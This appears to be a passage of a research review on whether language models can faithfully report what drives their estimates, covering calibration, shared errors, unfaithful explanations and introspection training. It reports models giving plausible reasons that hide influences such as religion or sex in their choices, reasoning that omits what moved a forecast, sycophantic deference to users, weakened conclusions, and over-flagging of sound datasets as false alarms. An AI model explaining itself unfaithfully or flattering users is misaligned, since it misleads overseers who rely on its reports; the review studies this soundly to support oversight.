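| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 11 | None | 1 / 7 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 of 11 | −0.01 to 0.23 | 0 / 11 / 0 |

Three of the models made no arithmetic errors, and DeepSeek's were small. The judgements varied more. For a result with an E-value of 1.32, Claude rated confounding "highly likely" as the explanation, while the others answered "possibly". DeepSeek answered "possibly" for every result, even though the E-values ranged from 1.32 to 4.25, so its answers would not help an overseer decide which results to check.

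These judgements have no answer key. In the smoking study, the original researchers thought it implausible that confounding explained any of their three results, but all four models answered "possibly" for the two weaker ones. ChatGPT and Claude answered "unlikely" for the strongest result, but distinguishing it from the other two doesn't make their answers right.

Xiang and colleagues also asked for three possible confounders per study, and all four models produced plausible ones. For lung fibrosis, they all listed genetic predisposition and dust or other workplace hazards. Nobody checked whether these factors are strongly enough associated with smoking and fibrosis to reach the E-value. Because the models were prompted to look for confounders, the test also doesn't show whether a model would have raised the problem on its own.

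### Ranges supplied by a model

A sensitivity analysis needs a range for each assumption, even when the list of assumptions is complete. If no expert supplies the ranges, the model has to, and the program will compute sensitivities even if those ranges are bad.

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested ranges of this kind on 178 statistics about health, salaries and company funding. A typical question asked for the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers combined the conditions at random so the answers were unlikely to appear in the models' training data. Each model gave its answer as a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a stated centre and width.

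The estimates were about as good as averaging the values for five people or companies from the dataset. The widths of the models' distributions were unreliable. If a bell curve is well calibrated, 80% of the true values should lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of its centre, but for company funding the best models needed three standard deviations to cover that share. The distributions were generally too narrow for health and funding and too wide for salaries, and the models tended to overestimate in all three areas. Wider distributions tended to go with larger errors for health statistics, but width was a poor guide to error for funding and salaries. Changing the prompts and settings made no meaningful difference.

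Suppose the model makes every range in the health agency's estimate too narrow in the same proportion, giving prevalence a factor of 1.7 either way instead of 3, the treatment effect 1.4 instead of 2, and the population 1.05 instead of 1.1. Each input's share of the log variance hardly changes, so the inputs keep the same ranking. But prevalence now runs only from 2.9% to 8.5%, which excludes its switching value of 2%, so the analysis wrongly shows that prevalence alone cannot reverse the decision.

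If the errors are uneven, the ranking can change as well. Suppose the model gives prevalence too narrow a range, a factor of 1.5, but gets the other ranges right. The effect then ranks above prevalence, as it would if a good survey had narrowed the prevalence range, even though no survey was done.

Renda and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini, and current ones may be better calibrated. Still, when the researchers combined o4-mini's distributions with five real data points, the result was more accurate than the data points alone about 70% of the time. A model's ranges are therefore a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, as long as the disclosure makes clear that they came from the model.

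### Errors that several models share

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a reason to expect that ranges will be much too narrow if an analyst bases them on the spread of answers from asking many times or asking several models. The study put 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, to 15 small and medium-sized open models and collected 2.51 million answers.

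They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means that the answer is too high by a factor of ten. The error of answer k to question j is

eⱼₖ = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is the further error that all its answers to question j share, and uⱼₖ is the scatter between those answers. Taking an average shrinks only the scatter. For the typical model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the errors. If ρ is that share, N answers contain as much information as

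N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones, so 30 answers were worth only about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers cut the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, it would have cut the error by at least 74%.

The spread of repeated answers reflects only the scatter, which was about 9% of the variance. If the agency set its range from that spread, it would get a factor of about 1.4 either way instead of 3, which is less than a third as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale.

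Combining different models helped a little. Teams of five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams made up of just one of those models, but none of the 4,928 combinations tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and after the researchers removed that tendency, their errors were still correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69. Debate between copies of a model made their answers look more reliable than they were, because three rounds reduced their disagreement by 93% but hardly changed their shared error.

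Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test frontier models or allow extended reasoning, so the figures may be too pessimistic for the systems an analyst would use. They also can't say why the models share errors. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be misleading, though removing those with suspect answer keys changed little. Still, an overseer shouldn't treat agreement between models on a range as independent confirmation until someone has measured how much those models' errors overlap.

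### From recognising a problem to reporting it

A model may identify a decisive assumption while it works and then write a conclusion that doesn't reflect it. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark of 203 tasks on real life-science data, many of which contain a planted problem. In one task, the agent has to find where a chemical mark occurs on the genome. The mark usually covers broad stretches, but the software's default setting detects narrow peaks. The software runs without an error and produces a result that looks complete but breaks up the broad stretches and underestimates their total length. An agent that simply runs the software with this default makes a load-bearing analytic choice without noticing.

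The graders scored whether agents recognized the problem separately from whether their conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis. Across eight models, agents got full credit for recognition in 425 analyses that contained a problem. In 126 of those (29.6%), they got only half credit for their conclusions. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Half credit means the conclusions were partly adequate, so this is not evidence that the agents concealed anything. But an overseer who read only the conclusions would have received a weaker warning than the agent's work justified.

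False alarms were common here too. Each model also received eight sound datasets, with the same instructions as for the faulty ones, and the models accepted only 19 of the 64. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on handling the planted data defects but accepted just one of its eight sound datasets, while Opus 5 accepted five. Eight datasets are too few to rank the models confidently, but the results show why a detection score means little without a count of false alarms, since an agent that objected to everything would detect every problem.

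At least when an analysis is explicit, the program that reruns it can write the largest changes and the switching values directly into the disclosure, and leave the model to explain them. This is a simple way to keep computed sensitivities from being left out of the conclusion.

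## Can models say what drives an estimate they give without showing a calculation?

Models with no special training in explaining themselves can only partly identify what drives such an estimate. Their explanations usually contain some accurate information, and they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. But they often omit influential factors, and models are bad at stating how much an input would have to change to alter their answer.

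### Reasons that sound right

If a user asks how likely a bill is to pass, and the message also contains an unrelated figure of 80%, that figure may pull the model's estimate upwards. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found this effect, known as anchoring, when models estimated quantities. But a model can explain its estimate by talking about committees and party leaders, as people usually do, whatever produced the estimate.

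The reasons models give for recommending a hotel also only partly match what drives their choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often models mentioned each attribute of a hotel with how much that attribute affected their choices. The attributes' rankings on the two measures agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the stated reasons. One model mentioned the brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only about 2% of the influence.

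The model may omit a factor that an overseer would badly want to know about. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debt was too high, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. An overseer who read the rejection would check the debt figure and find nothing wrong with it. The model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

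### Does a visible chain of reasoning settle it?

The reasoning a model writes before it answers may not show what influenced the answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* using forecasts, a common kind of estimate given without a calculation. They used a small model trained to forecast events from news articles. For each of 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and recorded whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did when the model answered the original prompt again.

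*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, criticises tests of explanations for overlooking this variation between runs. Sarfati and colleagues allowed for it in the reasoning, but they averaged only three runs for each probability, so some of the 460 shifts may be due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a change to one important clause. The 23% is therefore a rough figure. The model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more consistently. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model relied on it without mentioning it for only 2.5% of questions.

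They also made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its confidence hardly differed. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. So for many of these forecasts, the written reasoning may mostly justify an answer the model would have given anyway. The justification could still be correct, but its length and detail are not evidence that it is. Reasoning may matter more in tasks that need several intermediate steps.

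### Naming the main factors

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the factor a model named with the factor that best explained its behaviour. Models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f × (A's level − B's level on attribute f)

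The weight β_f measures how much the model's choices responded to attribute f. The driver is the attribute with the largest term in favour of the predicted choice. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named as most important was the driver only 61.0% of the time.

Some of those mismatches occurred where the formula's two largest terms were nearly equal. The disagreement rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where those terms were closest together and 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To test which account was better when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute from the question in 314 such cases. Removing the attribute the formula ranked highest changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. In these cases, the simple fitted formula was a better guide to what drove the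 choice than the model's own report.

A sensitivity disclosure would normally rank several assumptions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that. Eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models recommended a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and named the three most influential of the client's 18 details. The researchers then replaced each detail with a very different value and recorded how often the recommendation changed. The correlation between the stated order and the measured order averaged 0.35. In 57.6% of the comparisons, an unnamed detail had more effect than the weakest of the three named details.

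This last comparison is harsh because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed details with the weakest of three named ones. Each score also came from only three runs, so chance would produce some apparent omissions. But on average, changing a named detail altered the recommendation 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the three strongest unnamed details. A reviewer who checked only the named details would miss others that mattered about as much.

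Pawar and colleagues also masked all but one of a client's details to see whether that detail alone preserved the recommendation. By this measure, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger detail in 76% of cases with reasoning turned off and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning did not steadily improve how it ordered the details it did name.

### The smallest change that would alter the answer

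An overseer with a decision to make needs to know where the recommendation changes as well as what it depends on. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models a question much like this. The models predicted:

- whether a person earned more than $50,000, from age and education
- whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
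- whether a patient had heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers could therefore put every one to the model and map exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to revise each input so that it would have given the other answer. In one version of the request any revision would do, and in the other the model had to make the smallest revision that worked. They measured the overshoot of each successful revision as

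excess distance = distance to the model's revision − distance to the nearest input that changes the answer

on a scale where 1 is the full span of the dataset.

| | Any revision | Smallest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions that changed the answer, income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Revisions that were the smallest possible, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for OpenAI's o3 (income, house, heart) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

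When any revision that changed the answer would do, the models made much larger changes than necessary. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room, 46% of the time. When the models had to make the smallest revision that would change the answer, they usually changed too little. No model found the smallest possible revision more than 32% of the time on any task.

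Both failures would make a switching value useless. The health agency's screening programme averts more than the required 400 cases as long as prevalence is above 2%. If a model said its recommendation would change at a prevalence of 0.1%, that would be true, but an overseer who read it would not worry about a survey that found 1.5%, which is already too low. Saying that it would change at 4% would be false, because the programme would still avert 800 cases. The comparison is inexact because these models could change several inputs at once, and a question about a single input might be easier.

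The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. Unstable answers were not the main problem, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since the reasoning models failed even though they could compare distances almost perfectly. In 30 transcripts from one of these models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the revised input. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

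These models are old, and current ones may do better. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task, so improvement in general ability is weak evidence of improvement here. An overseer can often find the threshold without asking the model to state it. If the answer changes only once as age rises, the overseer can find the change among 80 possible ages by repeatedly halving the range, which takes seven questions plus some repeats to allow for chance.

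### Predicting the model's other answers

Harry Mayne and a different group of colleagues later reached a more favourable conclusion. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the counterfactual simulatability of 18 models' explanations on 7,000 pairs of questions about such things as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

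normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. This is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations eliminated about a third of the observers' errors. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures." When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, which again spared the women.

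Much of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge, because explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 31.7% with the unrelated models' explanations and 35.9% with the models' own. The difference is evidence of some privileged access.

People may benefit less than models do from a model's explanations of its answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct answers out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two model judges, which also assessed explanations from other models, gained about 15 and 31 percentage points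 in accuracy. Some of that gain may only reflect the judges guessing more often instead of declining to answer. On one set of questions, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often declined to answer. Still, a large gain for a model judge is poor evidence that a human overseer would gain as much.

The form of the explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared models' own reasons with lists of the passages that had most influenced an answer. The models did not write these lists. The researchers computed them by altering the text and observing the effect. GPT-5-mini then predicted how three small models would answer another question about the same text. These were the gains in exact matches, in percentage points:

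| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, as computed | 10 to 17 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Most influential word or word fragment, as computed | −1 to 1 |

A computed sentence was therefore much more useful than the reasons a model gave afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but partly because it contained information about the text that any model might use. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by 18. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over reasons written afterwards, so the ranking of formats probably depends on the task.

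### Assumptions the model supplies itself

All these experiments changed information in the prompt. An estimate given without a written calculation can also depend on an assumption the model supplies itself, such as an unstated guess about how often similar bills pass. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studied assumptions that models supply, though about users rather than quantities. The researchers suspected that models flatter people who ask for personal advice because the models assume those people want reassurance.

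They asked models for the assumptions in two ways. First, they asked models to describe the three most likely accounts of what the user was thinking and give each a probability. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers about personal advice and conflicts. Second, they asked models to score nine fixed dimensions from 0 to 1, such as whether the user wanted emotional support or was in the right.

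To test whether the assumptions affected behaviour, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal activity. Each probe learned to predict one of the stated scores, which gave a direction v in that activity. They then pushed the model along this direction while it wrote its reply:

h_steered = h + α × v

Here h is the model's internal activity and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support generally made replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Contrary to the hypothesis, models pushed towards assuming that users wanted objectivity gave more evasive replies. Effects on factual questions were weak and inconsistent.

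This is good evidence that something related to the stated assumptions influences the replies. It is weaker evidence that a particular statement correctly reports the assumption behind a particular reply, partly because some of the probes were trained on a different model's scores. Cheng and colleagues also found that asking for the assumptions first could make the reply more flattering. Asking for a disclosure before an estimate might likewise change the estimate.

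### Better predictions with the wrong threshold

The two results from Mayne's groups are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions without identifying the right threshold. Suppose a model, without showing a calculation, recommends funding the screening programme whenever prevalence is at least 4%, but its explanation gives the threshold as 2%. An observer has to predict the recommendation at each whole percentage from 1% to 10%. Without the explanation, the observer always predicts "fund" and is right seven times out of ten. With it, the observer also gets 1% right, for a total of eight. The normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 33%, near the top of the range that Mayne and colleagues measured. Yet the stated threshold is half the real one, and the observer is still wrong at 2% and 3%, where accuracy would matter most to an agency that suspected low prevalence.

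The 2026 experiment could not detect most errors of this kind. The researchers had grouped numerical inputs into bands, such as ages 18 to 30, so an explanation could be wrong about the exact threshold within a band without being penalized.

The 2025 result matters more when a quantitative estimate feeds a decision. The model may correctly disclose that prevalence is worth checking, but the overseer shouldn't rely on the model's stated switching value without a counterfactual test. The positive result is more relevant to an overseer who only wants to know where to look first, although the omissions in the adviser study mean the model's list shouldn't be the only guide.

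Very little of this evidence concerns numbers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues had three small models estimate the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. The models' explanations often disagreed with the measured influence of each input. But the researchers also asked, without showing the model an application, whether each input would generally help or hurt one, so some of the answers were views about lending rather than explanations of an estimate.

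None of these experiments tested whether a model can predict the size of a change, such as a 10% fall in its revenue forecast if twice as many customers left. They also didn't test whether a model can give the switching value of a single input, or identify a numerical assumption it supplied itself, such as the growth rate behind a forecast. An evaluator could start by asking for that growth rate in a separate conversation, then put different rates into the prompt and check whether the forecast changes as the model predicted.

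## Does training improve a model's account of what drives its answers?

Training improves these accounts, at least on tasks that resemble the training examples. In the closest quantitative test, it raised the correlation between the preferences models reported and the preferences that drove their choices from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Models have also learned to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their answer, and this skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training them to write free-form explanations was much less effective, and some of the explanations misled capable readers. None of these experiments used cost estimates, forecasts or financial models.

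### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

A model that explains a choice may only be repeating what people usually care about. If it says it picked a flat for its size, that could be true without showing self-knowledge, because most people like large flats. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving models randomly chosen preferences.

They invented 100 agents, each of whom made one kind of choice. For example, "Macbeth" chose between condos and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the agent had a random preference weight between −100 and +100 (these are separate from the weights inside a neural network). The agent picked the option with the higher score:

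score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

Here aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable, and ωᵢ is the agent's weight for that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each agent. The examples included the options and the agent's pick, but not the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per agent and fitted a formula to those choices, much as Freedman and Toni did with drugs and policies. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. These conversations contained none of the model's earlier choices, so it could not work out the weights from them.

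A second round of training used examples of accurate reports. The models saw the correct weights for 50 agents and then reported their weights for the other 50, and the researchers repeated this with the halves swapped. Finally, they tested 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no choices, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal. Here the models relied on their native preferences, meaning whatever they already assumed such a person would want. These were the correlations between reported and actual weights:

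| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Random preferences, after learning the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random preferences, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense about condos. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models' reports had almost no connection to the learned weights (first row). After GPT-4o learned the choices, its reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights (the square of the .54 correlation). Training on accurate reports raised that to 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about .80,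 or about 64% of the variation.

The improvement on native preferences is the most encouraging result for sensitivity disclosure, because the researchers trained the models only on preferences they had set, and the benefit extended to ones they had not. But the safeguard against guessing doesn't cover native preferences, since a model could guess its own cereal preferences from what shoppers generally like. Some of the improvement could also come from learning how to use the scale. A buyer who dislikes noise should give noise a negative weight, but a model that misread the scale as measuring importance would report a positive one. Examples of correct reports would correct that mistake without improving the model's self-knowledge.

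These weights also describe how a model chooses on average, while a sensitivity disclosure has to cover a particular result. If Macbeth cares a lot about ceiling height but both condos have the same height, ceilings played no part in the choice. And correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model could halve every weight it reported and get the same score. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could learn to state how far a forecast would move if an assumption changed.

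### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Researchers can't set random preferences for every kind of work, but they can observe how a model behaves when they change its input. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used this to turn counterfactual simulatability into a training reward. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a pair of questions. In the hint version, the first question includes a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the second leaves it out. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
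2. Have the model answer both, with written reasoning.
3. Give another model, the simulator, the first question with the reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the reasoning fails, have the model rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

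In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −R × log p(faithful) − 0.4 × R × log[1 − p(unfaithful)]

where p is the probability the model gives to a piece of reasoning and its answer. R is the weight on the example, which depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone.

This reward doesn't favour any particular answer, so a model can keep deferring to professors as long as it says so in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten their husband's last doughnut, and added that they thought the answer was no. The model answered no both before and after training. After training, though, it first explained in its reasoning why the answer should be yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

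With planted hints, the method worked very well. Hase and Potts measured how well a monitor that read the reasoning could tell which answers depended on the hint:

score = √(share of hint-driven answers caught × share of other answers correctly cleared)

The main reported gain was 35 percentage points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of the hint-driven answers, up from 12%, and raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of the others. Instructing the model to reason faithfully helped much less. For one large model, training outperformed the best instruction by 25 points.

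On the general questions, simulators became only about 2 points more accurate. In two of the four sets of questions, that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, and the reasoning was no more informative. There was no gain on a standard test of factual knowledge. The gap between planted hints and general questions is probably due to how much the model has to find. With a planted hint, it only has to report whether one conspicuous sentence mattered, whereas its answer to a general question could depend on almost anything. Most load-bearing assumptions are more like the general case, because nobody has planted or marked them.

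The skill was narrow in other ways too. Models trained on hints in favour of an answer got much better at admitting that the hints had influenced them, and the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72%. For hints against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, even though Hase and Potts included such hints in a training run. They also saw no transfer between the hint questions and the general ones. If quantitative work is similar, a model trained to disclose its growth rates might be no better at disclosing which years of data it excluded.

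### CHIVE

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a more varied training set from real conversations. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and resampling the responses. A separate AI judge reviews the evidence.

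In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code. One function in the code, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The original names had caused the mistake, but a reader of Gemma's explanation would have had no particular reason to suspect them.

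Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments to label claims for training. Each claim is that a specific edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They label a claim true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, false if it shifted the rate by 15 or less, and leave out anything in between. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator picked each one as worth testing. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

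They trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 such claims respectively. Each model was given its own response to a prompt and answered a yes-or-no question such as "would renaming these inputs change your answer?" The training carried over to conversations from a different source and to planted hints that the models had never trained on.

Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost every question about hints. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where removing the user's opinion would have changed its moral judgement, and in only 9% of the cases where it wouldn't. The larger model got better at giving true claims a higher probability than false ones, but it still said yes in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, so an overseer who saw only its yes-or-no answers would have missed most of what it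 had learned.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the same conversations and questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training in predicting the Qwen models. On new investigations, the trained models came close to Opus but didn't clearly beat it. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, many of which had no clear mechanism behind them, the trained models did slightly better than Opus. Training brought a small model close to the level of a strong outside model. That is useful, but an overseer who can afford to run the stronger model may not need the training.

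### When explanations mislead

A yes-or-no prediction only helps an overseer who already knows what to ask. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations that listed the causes of a behaviour, the experiments that supported them, and the suspected causes that experiments had ruled out. They tested these explanations by having five other models use them to predict the effects of edits.

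Explanations from the untrained models didn't help readers. Those from the trained models helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate than when they read the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the drop to confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. When asked directly why it had given an answer, the larger trained model's accuracy at saying whether a planted hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve.

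The form of the training examples may be part of the cause. They include measured results, such as how often the mistake occurs after each renaming, but a model answering a user has run no such experiments and can imitate the examples only by guessing the numbers. The same could easily happen with sensitivity disclosures. A model trained on thousands of statements like "at a prevalence of 1.7%, the programme would avert 333 cases" could learn to write them for forecasts where it has nothing to calculate.

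These tests may underestimate how much training helps. Strong readers already predicted well from the conversation, so explanations had little room to improve their predictions, and a correct explanation might not address the edit being tested. In cases with a single clear trigger, trained models mentioned it more often than untrained ones. But the same pipeline produced both the training examples and the answer key, and Karvonen and colleagues treat that result as preliminary.

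These results also differ from those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that untrained models' explanations helped every time. The tasks may explain the difference. Mayne's group mostly used short descriptions with a fixed set of features, while CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in long, messy conversations. Forecasting one number from six stated facts is more like the tasks Mayne's group used, while analysing a folder of company documents is more like CHIVE's.

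### Explaining a model that training has changed

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves. The labels describe the model as it was before training, so by the end it may have learned to explain a model that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to say how its answer would change without a particular cue, such as a hint, a first-person framing of a moral dilemma, or a statement of the user's role. The training objective was

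loss = −log p(correct explanation) + λ × drift

where drift measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. When the original and trained models would have behaved differently, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral dilemmas and 63% for user roles. This is surprising because every label had described the original model. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

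The explanations also remained accurate when other training changed the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions, which it could not have known beforehand, without showing it any explanations of those answers. It still correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answers 90.5% of the time. Developers might therefore be able to train disclosure alongside other behaviour without collecting new labels after each change.

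When the researchers replaced some labels with random wrong answers, the effect appeared if at least 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60% or below. Labels from a Llama model worked even though the two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples, but accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Each model in the study learned only one narrow task, so none had to choose among several possible influences.

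Labels for an explicit analysis, such as a spreadsheet, stay correct when the model changes, because the spreadsheet's sensitivity to its assumptions doesn't depend on the model reading it. Labels go out of date only for unwritten estimates, where they describe the model's own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that applying a similar penalty to 1% of training examples kept a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not make the predictions more accurate, but applying it this way would let a developer add this training to a finished model without altering much else.

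### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether trained models draw on information about their own processing that an outsider lacks. The usual test trains two models on the same data about one of them. If the model described in the data does better, it may have this privileged access. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test in which Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

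The largest advantage comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, to predict what would happen to the Qwen model's answer in two situations. In one, the researchers removed a hint from the question. In the other, they replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different prompt. These are the shares of exactly correct predictions:

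| Model making the prediction | Hint removed | Internal activity replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with the same two models and found that neither had an advantage in learning about itself. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and on the same number about the other, and in both cases the other model did as well as the model the claims were about. They aren't sure why their result differs. The advantage may be fragile, or models may need more data to show it on such varied questions, because they first have to learn how the target generally behaves.

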